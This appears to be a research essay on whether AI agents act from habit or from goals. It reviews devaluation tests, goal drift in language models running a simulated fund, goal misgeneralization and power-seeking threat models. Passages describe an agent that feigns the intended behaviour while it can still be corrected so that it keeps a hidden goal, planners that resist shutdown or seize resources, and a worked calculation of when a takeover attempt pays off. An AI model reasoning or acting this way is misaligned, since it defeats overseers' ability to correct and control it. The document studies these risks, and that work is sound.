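Some researchers build both kinds of control into one system. Han, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Habits and Goals in Synergy*, give their simulated robot a small set of numbers that they call its "intention". When the robot acts from habit, it draws the intention from a fixed probability distribution that doesn't depend on a goal. When it has a goal, such as reaching a place, it searches for an intention that its world model predicts will achieve that goal. The same network then turns either kind of intention into movement.

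To find a goal-directed intention, the robot tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

free energy = prediction error + D(goal-directed ‖ habitual)

The prediction error measures how far the predicted future is from the goal, and D measures how much the goal-directed distribution differs from the habitual one. If both distributions are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, D is half the squared distance between their centres. D is therefore 0.5 when the intention is 1 unit away from habit, and 2 when it is 2 units away. The robot can depart from its habits, but a bigger departure requires a bigger reduction in prediction error.

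*Simplicity versus adaptability*, the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology's account of the group's later work, says that the system could combine its habits to plan for goals it had never trained for. It also became more habitual with practice. Its habitual behaviour grew less random, and the system favours whichever behaviour is more certain.

*Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* describes a design called GEMS that keeps the two controllers apart. GEMS generates everyday behaviour for simulated people. Its habits come from a list of 571 pairs of cues and actions, which the designers compiled from existing research, so it does not have to form them through practice. The goal-directed controller uses a language model to propose actions, predict their results and score them. A third component picks the action with the highest total

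U = w × Q + (1 − w) × H

where Q is the action's score for reaching the goal, H is the strength of the habit, and w falls when the simulated person is stressed, tired or distracted. Suppose a planned action has a Q of 0.8 and an H of 0, while a habitual one has a Q of 0.2 and an H of 0.9. If w is 0.7, the planned action wins by 0.56 to 0.41. If stress halves w to 0.35, the habit wins by about 0.66 to 0.28.

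### No separate part to remove

An engineer could delete the list of habits from GEMS and leave its planner intact, much as researchers removed a habit in rats by damaging the dorsolateral striatum. A trained network may lack even the partial boundary between habit and planning found in rats, because nobody assigned the two to separate parts of the network.

The nearest equivalent to a brain lesion is an experiment on the Sokoban network. Taufeeque and colleagues erased what its 59 path channels had carried over from the previous step, and the rate at which the network solved levels fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced the rate by only 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still caused a fall of 41.3%, so the difference in the number of channels does not explain the gap.

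So the plan has a location in this network, but the result is unlike the one in rats. A rat that loses its goal-directed system can still press a lever out of habit, whereas the network became much worse at its task. Some of the remaining channels hold rules of thumb for choosing a move, but Taufeeque and colleagues don't report whether these work like habits. The damage was also mild, because the network could start a new plan at every step from the current board.

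In Han and colleagues' robot, habits and plans share the network that produces movement, so damage to that network would affect both. Habits and plans are probably even harder to separate in language models. Hanna and Ameisen found that models use different mechanisms to choose "an" and to rhyme, and they describe the models' planning as a collection of piecemeal abilities. A model might plan in one task and respond by rote in another, or do both within a sentence, so results from one task are weak evidence about another.

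Researchers can measure and alter a neural network's activity far more precisely than a rat brain's. But they would have to find the relevant mechanisms separately for each task, and according to Hanna and Ameisen, such work is still rare on open models with more than 8 billion parameters.

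## What happens when an AI system's outcome is devalued?

An experimenter can tell a rat's habit from a goal-directed action without looking inside its brain, and should be able to do much the same with an AI system. Schulz and Scheuber propose an experiment for doing this with AI, but report no results from it. They want to know whether people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who keep responding for worthless outcomes have very strong habits or weak goal-directed control. Studying a machine that behaved the same way might show which explanation to test first.

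### The rat experiment on a machine

The experimenters train two identical copies of an agent to earn rewards by responding to cues, one briefly and the other for much longer. They then devalue the outcome. They can tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless, much as a message told the students in the experiment with gold bars and diamonds. Or they can set the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase without saying so, which is closer to making a rat ill in its home cage. Both copies then respond to the cues again without feedback, as a rat does in an extinction test.

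Experimenters can make exact copies of a trained model and give each copy a different treatment, whereas no two rats are alike. They still need many runs, because a language model picks its words partly at random, so two identical copies may act differently.

A separate devaluation phase is hard to arrange for a neural network. Removing the lever protects a rat's learned responses during this phase, but removing the cues may not protect a network's, because further training can change connections that those responses also use. The agent might then respond less only because the extra training had disrupted what it knew. When devaluation is done by training, Schulz and Scheuber recommend a control copy that is trained for the same number of steps on neutral material. It would serve the same purpose as the rats that received the injection without having just eaten.

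Telling the agent about the change avoids this problem but creates another. Language models have read descriptions of habits, and perhaps of these very experiments, so a model might produce the expected result just by continuing the text in a likely way. Schulz and Scheuber suggest two checks. One is to ask language models from other developers to predict the result. If they get it right, the result can't show whether the agent has a habit or is following what it has read. The other is a "told copy", which reads a description of the training instead of going through it. If the told copy also keeps responding, the training may not have created a habit. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or put them into comparable states, and none used either check.

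### Strong habits or weak goals

If the agent keeps responding for the worthless outcome, the two explanations predict different results in three further comparisons.

| Test | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| Compare brief and long training | The agent keeps responding after either | The agent keeps responding only after long training |
| Test which outcome each response earns | The agent's knowledge is poor | The agent's knowledge is intact |
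| Silence the pathway from cue to response | The agent still keeps responding | The agent stops responding for the worthless outcome |

The test of knowledge comes from an experiment by Gillan and colleagues. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder knew less than healthy people about which outcome each response earned. Someone who doesn't know which outcome a response earns has no reason to stop responding when that outcome loses its value.

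Silencing the habit pathway resembles damaging the dorsolateral striatum in a rat. Schulz and Scheuber consider this the most informative test, because the agent reads the same text before and after, so the text can't explain a change in its behaviour. But the test requires a habit pathway that experimenters can separate from the rest of the network, and a trained network may not have one.

*Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* describes simulated people whose designers gave them a habit system. For example, if the goal has a weight of 0.7 and habit a weight of 0.3, an action that scores 0.8 for reaching the goal and has a habit strength of 0.9 totals 0.83. If the outcome becomes worthless, the total falls to 0.27, which still beats the 0.21 total of an unpractised action that scores 0.3 for the goal. Setting the habit strength to zero reduces the devalued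 action's total to zero, and the simulated person does something else. This matches the prediction for excess habit, but only because the designers wrote the formula that way. A match would be stronger evidence in an agent that had developed the pattern through its own training.

The thirsty rats suggest a result that fits neither explanation. An agent might know which outcome each response earns but still use the outcome's old value, because the separate phase did not teach it the new one. Its knowledge would be intact, but silencing the habit pathway would not make it stop. Experimenters could test for this by offering the outcome directly and seeing whether the agent still takes it, as they do when they put pellets in the food tray before a test.

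If an agent stops responding after the outcome is devalued, the result is also hard to interpret, because an agent using the successor representation that Carvalho and colleagues describe could pass the test without planning.

### Agency as a response to changed consequences

Contingency degradation, the other standard test, changes what an action does instead of what its outcome is worth. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases a definition of agency on a similar idea. Roughly, an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world in a different way.

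Their example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90% and on the left otherwise. The mouse's chances of getting it are

P(cheese | go right) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

P(cheese | go left) = 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

ΔP, the difference the choice makes, is therefore 0.4. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips half the time, both chances become 0.5 and ΔP is zero, as in contingency degradation. If the mouse slips 75% of the time, it does better by aiming left. A mouse that knows this and changes direction is an agent under the definition.

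The definition also lets experimenters find out which outcome an agent is pursuing. Suppose a robot collects batteries, perhaps for their own sake or perhaps to power its arm. The experimenters make the batteries useless for the arm and then move them somewhere else. If the robot knows about both changes and still goes to the new place, its goal is the batteries themselves. This could help reveal hidden goals that a devaluation test may miss.

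Kenton and colleagues criticise an earlier definition by Orseau and colleagues because it depends only on what a system does. A rock of the right size to block a pipe is ideal for stopping water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. The same problem could affect any test based only on behaviour in a single setting, including the formal test of goal misgeneralization by Langosco and colleagues.

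Whether a system adapts can depend on where the experimenter draws its boundary. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat will carry on as before, so it is not an agent by itself. But the thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the replacement. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues consider the reinforcement learning process an agent, but usually not the trained network, because it no longer learns. The network that ran past the coin was therefore probably not an agent in this sense. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every measurement of agency depends on a frame of reference.

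Some networks adapt after training, as the one that Wang and colleagues trained on the two-step task did. But Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent is easier to satisfy than the extinction test used on rats. They let the mouse in their example discover a change through repeated trials. Given enough trials, a rat that relies on cached values would adjust too, so it could count as an agent and still fail the extinction test.

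The philosopher Patrick Butlin comes closer to the psychologists' distinction. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2024), Butlin argues that reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency, and that those that also use a model to search ahead can do something that can reasonably be called acting for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) is stricter, requiring the ability to model what different actions would lead to for agency of any sort.

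In an earlier paper, *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), Butlin argues that systems trained by supervised learning, or learning from examples of the right answer, are not agents. Like reinforcement learners, they learn to give different outputs for different inputs, but only reinforcement learning takes account of an output's later effects. By this standard, a delivery robot that learned its shortcut from reward would be an agent, but one that learned it only by copying recorded trips would not. Many language models have had both kinds of training, so they are hard to classify without testing how they behave.

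Schulz and Scheuber ran one such test with sixteen pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair performed the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on its actions. That copy later learned a new task faster in all sixteen pairs. The models were therefore sensitive to the link between action and reward during training. However, the experiment did not test whether the models would give up an action that no longer affected their rewards, and it did not include a told copy.

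### Carrying on with an old goal

Experiments on goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal over time, come closer to devaluation. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave four language models a simulated investment fund to manage. They instructed each model to reduce the emissions of the companies it invested in, but to pursue profit first until the fund reached a certain size. The model had to check the fund's size, notice when the profit phase was over and change its investments. When that phase ended, more than 95% of its portfolio was in profitable companies with high emissions.

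The researchers measured drift in two ways over the next ten trading quarters. Drift through action was how much smaller a share of its available money the model put into low-emission companies than in a run without a profit phase. A share of 60% instead of 80% would give a score of 0.2. Drift through inaction was the extra share of the portfolio that remained in high-emission companies at the end.

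Longer profit phases led to more drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in 240 runs, and even after 64 quarters it had kept very few of the stocks it should have sold. All the models were more likely to keep investments they should have sold than to make new ones of the wrong kind.

The models' behavior resembles that of a rat that keeps pressing a lever after long training, but the practice had not changed the models' connections. It was present only in the context, the text a model reads before each reply, so starting a new conversation would have removed it, whereas a rat still has its habit the next day.

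Arike and colleagues tested what in that text caused the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the models' replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests the models were copying the pattern of their earlier replies, even when it made no sense. Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive, because most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant. If they are right, drift resembles a habit based on repetition more than one based on cached values.

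Some models may also have adopted the temporary goal. In the version where messages from investors pressed for profit, Arike and colleagues asked the models at the end what their goal was. In most runs, GPT-4o mini stated a goal that departed from its instructions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. If a model has adopted profit as its goal, its purchases of profitable stocks are goal-directed, not habitual. But its answer might just continue the same pattern, so it doesn't show whether the model has adopted the goal.

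### Changing the goal without warning

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to devaluation by instruction. A model pursued profit for 15 quarters, then the researchers changed the goal in its opening instructions to reducing emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, but the version of Sonnet that reasons before it answers was good at switching. Mixed strategies were very rare.

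The models that failed may have missed the change of goal, since no message announced it and everything else in the conversation still suggested that the goal was profit. The experimenters also sent messages opposing whichever goal was active, so after the switch the models were under pressure to return to profit. A person who kept pursuing profit in these conditions would not necessarily be acting out of habit, and the same is true of the models.

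A general tendency to ignore the opening instructions is a less likely explanation. Menon and colleagues tested this separately by giving models one goal in those instructions and the opposite goal in a later message. Qwen was among the better models at following the opening instructions and the Gemini models were among the worst, the reverse of how they did when the goal changed.

In another experiment, models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 quarters. Most newer models had barely drifted when they managed the fund from the start. After reading GPT-4o mini's record, however, Qwen and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further in the same direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the assigned goal. Practice can't explain this drift, because Qwen and Gemini hadn't made the earlier choices. They may have copied the pattern, or taken the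 record as evidence of what their employer wanted.

Unclear instructions explain some of the drift. GPT-5-mini struggled to return fully to the assigned goal until the instructions stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held. Ability also matters. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that an agent may consistently fail because a task is too hard for it rather than because it has no goal. Menon and colleagues saw signs of this in the reasoning version of Sonnet, which usually seemed to identify the right goal after taking over but had trouble pursuing it. When models took over a simpler task, ordering patients in an emergency room queue, only Qwen showed much lasting drift. These models are all older than the leading models of late 2026, which may behave differently.

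### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

A goal-directed agent should put more effort into getting an outcome it wants more. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether seven language models do this. They gave each model many pairs of outcomes to choose between, such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting different policies, and ranked the outcomes from its choices. The rankings were consistent enough to predict about 94% of the choices that weren't used to make them.

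The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. In the prompt, a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model wrote every piece twice, once for an outcome near the top of its own ranking and once for an outcome near the bottom. Three language models judged which version was better without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

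Across 8,400 pairs, excluding ties, the judges preferred the version written for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is about what chance would produce. A larger gap between the two outcomes made no difference, and neither did letting the models reason before writing the essays. The models could do better work, since the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time when the prompt simply urged them to do well.

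The models may have been writing in a practised way whatever was at stake, but this would not be a habit that developed from goal-directed action, because the experimenters had not trained them to earn these outcomes. In Perez and Dickinson's terms, the models may have lacked the belief that their writing would bring about the outcome, since the competition was imaginary and only the best entry would win. They may also have lacked a desire for the outcome, which is how Zhou and Ackerman interpret the result. Or they may have been working for something else, such as doing what the user asked, which would explain why direct encouragement was so effective.

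The models did react to some outcomes. When the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, the judges preferred the models' work to work written with no outcome on offer only 40.5% of the time. However, developers had probably trained the models to avoid the causes the experimenters picked, so the harmful wording may have led to poorer work without the models predicting what the money would do.

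Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's disturbing preferences in choice tests are not necessarily a safety concern. That seems reasonable as far as the quality of the model's writing is concerned, but preferences may matter more when a model has to choose what to do. They cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models.

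### When a familiar tool stops working

It is hard to judge whether a language model is too persistent without knowing what its training gave it reason to expect. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by training small language models from scratch on 9 million games of a text puzzle. In a typical game, a locked chest blocks the way out of a room, and the player has a key and a hammer. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never does. In a few games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always does.

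One failure of the key might just be bad luck. If v is the share of locks that have changed, the probability that this lock has changed after k failures is

P(k) = v / (v + (1 − v) × 0.2ᵏ)

When 5% of locks have changed, the probability P that a player's lock has changed is 21% after the key fails once and 57% after it fails twice. On the last attempt, the key works with probability 0.8 × (1 − P) and the hammer with probability P, so the hammer is better once P is above about 44%. A player with time for three attempts should therefore try the key twice and then the hammer.

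The models learned from the games of a player who switched with probability P, and they copied this closely. They assigned the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two. After the researchers trained them with rewards for getting out of the room, these probabilities became 10% and 77%. The models had become more persistent after one failure, when another try with the key made sense, and less persistent after two. Rewards could have made them stubborn in both cases, since the key usually works.

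Training failed to teach the models to switch to the hammer when the original games rarely showed a player doing so in time. The training compared groups of attempts at the same puzzle and strengthened whatever did better than the group's average. If no attempt in a group switched and won, training on that group could not strengthen switching. When players in the original games had switched after at most 1 in 232 double failures, none of 90 training runs taught the models to switch, and the already small probability of switching fell by a quarter to a half.

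These models had too little experience of the hammer working, though an observer might describe their behavior as a strong habit of using the key. With four to eight times as much training at the 1 in 232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch. A run usually learned to switch for all nine tested obstacles or for none, so a successful model had learned a general rule for what to do when the usual tool fails.

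The experiment is closer to contingency degradation than to outcome devaluation, because it changed what the key did but kept the value of leaving the room the same, and the models saw each failure as it happened. Switching to the hammer could itself be a habit, triggered by two failures in a row. To rule this out, the experiment would have to make leaving the room worthless and test whether the models still used the hammer.

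## Does planning make a wrong goal more dangerous?

In the locked-chest puzzle, a player that gives up on the key and tries the hammer gets out of the room more often, which is an improvement only if the player should get out. The same flexibility may make an agent that has learned the wrong goal harder to stop.

Suppose an agent has learned to reach the right-hand end of a video game level, although its designers wanted it to collect a coin, as in the experiment by Langosco and colleagues. Reaching the end is worth 1 to the agent, and each step subtracts 0.01. One version of the agent plans, while the other has learned a habit of moving right.

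The operators put a barrier across the usual path. A 12-step detour leads through a room of equipment, which the agent would break on its way. The planner values the detour at 1 − 12 × 0.01 = 0.88, compared with 0 for stopping, so it takes the detour. It gives the equipment no value. A harmless 30-step detour would be worth only 0.70, so the planner would choose it only if it counted the broken equipment as a loss of more than 0.18. The habit-driven agent walks into the barrier and keeps pushing. Real agents do get stuck like this. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on the same game jumped up and down indefinitely, ignoring a coin to its left.

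Now suppose the operators clear the path but make the right-hand end worthless to the agent. Every route carries a penalty and no reward, so the planner stays where it is. The habit-driven agent sets off as usual, because its choice doesn't depend on the value of that end.

But the operators may believe that the agent was pursuing the coin, and devalue the coin instead. Then neither agent changes its behaviour. The planner would have been easy to correct if the operators had devalued its actual goal. The mistake is easy to make because the coin always lay at the right-hand end during training.

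*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) describes a test that could help operators check whether an agent has a suspected goal. If an agent runs right in order to get the coin, it should change course once it is certain to get the coin anyway. An agent trained on levels with coins in many places did change course. The agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level kept to its course, so it had not intended to get the coin. The test can rule out a suspected goal, but it may not reveal the real one. An agent acting purely from habit would not change course whatever outcome the operators guaranteed.

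### Actions that training never rewarded

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for networks that learn to search internally, as the Sokoban network did. Hubinger and colleagues point out that such a network can find an action for a new situation as soon as it arises, without further training.

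This is a good reason to build planners, but it also means that a planner with a wrong goal may do harmful things its designers never saw in training and so could not penalise. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose goal is to have as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest way to get dust is to clean the floor, so the robot seems to work well. In a home with a potted plant, it may find that vacuuming up the soil is quicker. Rats showed similar inventiveness in pursuing something harmful when they solved a new puzzle every day to reach cocaine.

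Better knowledge can make such a system behave worse. Another of their imaginary robots wants to reduce the amount of stuff in existence, and mistakenly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. It cleans well only because of this mistake. If it finds out where the dirt goes, it will stop cleaning and look for something that does reduce the amount of stuff.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the same point about planners that learn both a model of what their actions do and a model of reward. Improving the action model usually makes an agent more reliable, but if the reward model is biased, it makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong thing. Engineers who respond to such an agent's failures by improving its action model could increase the damage.

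### Resources and staying switched on

A planner may also seek things that were never part of its goal. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) focuses on systems that make and carry out plans using a model of the world good enough to predict what they would gain from money, computing power or continued operation. A capable planner has some reason to seek these things because they help with almost any goal.

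Carlsmith gives the example of a system that runs an electricity grid and, because of a problem with its objectives, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. This could do serious harm, but only through the grid. The system would be far more dangerous if it hacked into other computers to work out how to supply that town, or resisted attempts to take the grid away from it. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance that power-seeking AI would destroy humanity's long-term potential by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%, but called the estimate subjective and highly unstable.

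Hubinger and colleagues use a small example to show how a planner might avoid correction. The designers want an agent to reach corner A of a grid, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. The agent will make five attempts, and the designers will correct it only during the first two. If it goes to B on the first attempt, they change its goal, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two attempts, they don't change its goal, and it can go to B on the other three. To reason like this, the agent needs a goal that extends beyond the current attempt, some understanding of how its designers are training it, and an expectation that the training will end.

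A planner that can foresee a change to its goal has a reason to prevent it, because losing its current goal is a bad outcome by that goal's standard. This makes a planner harder to correct than it looked when the operators made the right-hand end worthless.

Planning alone does not make an AI seek power. AlphaGo plans, but it has no model of anything beyond the Go board. In a later essay, Carlsmith adds that an AI's plans must drive its behaviour, and that it must stick to a plan long enough to carry it out and care about results far enough in the future. An AI with ten minutes to finish a piece of code may not have time to break into other computers, even if the extra power would help.

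The AI must also prefer seeking power to its best alternative before it will try. Suppose it values seizing power at 1, failing in the attempt at 0, and doing its job at 0.9. It should try only if its chance of success is above 90%. If it values doing its job at 0.3, any chance above 30% is enough. Operators can therefore reduce the risk without fixing the goal, by making success less likely or the alternative more attractive. These measures help much less against an AI that could take over easily and in many ways, because even a small advantage from taking over might then be enough to make it try.

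A system may also seek power without planning. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, consider an advanced AI that runs entirely on learned rules of thumb. Training keeps the rules that prove useful, and acquiring resources is useful for most goals, so some of these rules may lead the system to acquire power. Carlsmith describes a possible small-scale case in which AI agents playing hide-and-seek learned to take control of blocks and ramps without being directly rewarded for it. It is unclear how much the agents were planning.

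A learned rule of this kind probably covers only resources like those the system encountered in training, while a planner can work out how a resource it has never had would be useful. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also think a very advanced AI would probably be able to plan, because planning is so useful and networks can learn it in training.

### How quickly do real planners adjust?

The main counterargument is that a planner stops as soon as its goal loses value, whether the goal was wrong from the start or has gone out of date. The planner in the example did so by definition, but AI systems that learn a world model often fail to stop when this happens.

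*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) uses a test inspired by experiments on people and rodents. An agent first learns that one exit gives a reward of 4 and another gives 2. The experimenters then cut the first reward to 1 and, for this phase of training, start the agent in a small zone around that exit. It can't leave the zone without ending the run, so it can discover that the reward has dropped but can't practise going to the other exit. The experimenters then test the agent from starting points all over the map, where it should usually head for the exit with the reward of 2.

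On a simple grid, three model-based agents learned the original task equally well, but only one changed its behavior when the reward fell. That agent used its world model to update the value of randomly chosen places, so the lower reward affected its values across the whole map. The second agent updated only the value of its current place, so what it learned never spread beyond the zone. The third predicted two steps ahead, assuming that it would keep behaving as it had in training.

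A model-free agent in the same test kept going to the devalued exit and collected a reward of 1. The two planners that failed wandered back and forth most of the time and collected nothing. So a planner that only partly adapts to a change may lose its old behaviour without finding a better one.

PlaNet and DreamerV2, larger systems that learn world models from images, also adapted poorly to the lower reward. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) had reported that the game-playing program MuZero adapted much better than a model-free agent but still fell well short of ideal.

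The difficulty arises partly because these systems learn from stored experience. Old records of the exit conflict with new ones, but discarding all the old records makes the system forget the rest of the map. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) got PlaNet and DreamerV2 to adapt by removing only the old records of the area near the change. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) found that the ordinary versions still failed, and proposed separate world models for different parts of the environment. Whether a planner is easier to correct therefore depends on design details that have little to do with how well it performs its original task.

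These agents had to discover that the reward was lower. Operators could avoid this problem if they could edit the goal directly. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that engineers may be able to specify or train a system's objective directly if they build the search into the system rather than leave the network to learn it. But if the system has to learn what its designers want, it may still get this wrong in unfamiliar situations.

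### Plans that go wrong

Errors in a world model limit how well a planner can pursue any goal, including a bad one. Suppose each step of a plan goes as predicted 95% of the time, and one surprise ruins the plan. A 12-step plan then succeeds about 54% of the time (0.95¹²), and a 50-step plan about 8% of the time. *The LoCA Regret* warns that errors could build up in this way in MuZero when its environment is partly random.

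This protects people less than it might seem to. In the example, even a planner that knows about these errors values the detour at about 0.54 − 0.12 = 0.42, which is still better than stopping, so it may break the equipment and then fail to reach the end. A planner that doesn't know how unreliable its model is will attempt much longer plans that have little chance of working. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns in particular against confident errors, and argues that future systems must be able to tell what they know from what they are extrapolating.

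Planning does let engineers check an agent's targets before it acts on them. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with agents that propose a target and then plan how to reach it, and that can favour targets they can't reach. Adding a component that rejects targets it estimates to be infeasible should reduce both incompetence and the pursuit of wrong goals. It would not reject a harmful target that the agent could reach, such as the right-hand end of the level, but engineers could in principle screen targets for other faults. An agent that goes straight from situation to action proposes no targets to screen.

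### What experiments on wrong goals have found

The coin game was one of several in the 2022 study by Langosco and colleagues. In another, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the experimenters moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. In a third, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When it was then put in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

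The agent had come to treat a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows mathematically that a small mistake in the reward can have the same effect. In its example, the real goal gives a large reward M, but reaching it commits the agent to a long time in a state that gives no reward. If the designers mistakenly give a small reward for an intermediate state on the way to the goal, an agent that waits there can average M/20 per step. Pursuing the real goal averages only M/100 per step if it takes 100 steps each time, so an agent that maximises its reward never leaves the intermediate state. An agent could therefore hoard resources because it had learned to value them, without working out what they were for.

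Langosco and colleagues also found that two parts of the coin agent, the actor and the critic, had learned different goals. The actor chooses the moves, while the critic estimates how good each situation is and guides the actor's training. The critic gave the highest value to standing beside the wall at the end of the level. When the experimenters let the agent pass through that wall, it kept running right in all 114 cases. Lowering the critic's value for the wall would not have stopped the agent, at least not without more training, because the actor doesn't use the critic's estimates when it chooses a move.

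*Goal Misgeneralization*, by Rohin Shah and colleagues, reports further cases. In one, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow an expert that knew the order. When the experimenters replaced the expert with a bot that always went the wrong way, the agent kept following the bot, even though it could observe that it was losing points. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. When the experimenters instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. The agent's competence made the outcome worse, but following a leader round obstacles takes skill and doesn't necessarily require planning.

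More varied training often helps. When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* explains why rare cases can fail to correct a goal. Standard training maximises average reward, so if the coin is away from the end in one level in 1,000, an agent that always runs to the end loses at most about a thousandth of its average reward. The paper proposes minimising regret instead, which is how far the agent falls short of the best possible result, and concentrating training on the levels where regret is greatest. In theory this prevents goal misgeneralization. In simple grid worlds, existing methods of this kind did better than standard training but did not always find the ideal policy.

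Later training may also fail to remove a goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Most of them then trained on a second object. The researchers offered each agent a choice of two objects in 276 combinations, nearly all of them new to it, and tested whether its choices fitted a simple formula:

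P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 1 point more than B, for example, the agent should choose A about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences among objects they had never had to choose between.

Those preferences still reflected the first stage of training after the second ended, even when the two objects shared no features. When they did share a feature, the agent came to value it more and learned less about what was new. Retraining a habit-driven system could likewise leave traces of the goal its operators were trying to replace. However, these were small networks in simple mazes, and each stage of training lasted only 3 million steps.

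It is also hard to guess which wrong goal an agent will learn. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem or a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

None of this shows how much difference planning makes. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained had no built-in planner, and the study does not address whether any learned to plan. Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment comparing model-based and model-free agents trained toward the same wrong goal. The test by Wan and colleagues comes closest, but their agents had learned the right goal before it changed. A fair comparison would also have to match the two agents for skill, because a more skilled agent could do more damage whether or not it plans.

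### Consistent goals or a hot mess?

All these arguments assume that a failing AI pursues the same wrong goal from one occasion to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how far this is true of language models. They gave each model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

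Suppose the right answer is 0. A model that always answers 2 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 2 half the time and −2 the other half averages 0, so it has no bias. Its variance is 4 and its incoherence is 1. The two models have the same total error, but only the first always errs in the same direction.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. This pattern also appeared when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so it doesn't arise only because harder questions take longer. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest,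 although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This would weaken the case against planners, since an agent that can't stick to a plan is unlikely to gain much power. Their conclusion also fits the calculation about long plans, in which small errors ruined most 50-step plans.

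This result has several limitations. Incoherence is the share of a model's error that is random. It doesn't measure how much harm each failure does, so a model whose failures are mostly random could still have a few consistent ones that do more harm. Most of the tasks had a right answer and gave the models little opportunity to pursue a goal of their own. Developers can also reduce incoherence by combining several attempts or allowing more reasoning. The models date from 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

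Consistent errors are not evidence of planning either. A rat that presses a lever from habit, or an agent that always runs past the coin, makes the same mistake every time, so it would have low incoherence by this measure.

### Habits on a large scale

A habit-driven system can also do great harm if people run enough copies of it. Suppose a program that approves payments has learned to trust any request in a familiar format, and that one request in 1,000 is a £50 fraud. If 10,000 copies each approve 20 requests a minute, they lose £10,000 a minute, or £600,000 an hour. The copies share the same habit, so they can't catch one another's mistakes. A planner that gave the losses some weight could predict them and stop, but this program doesn't predict them.

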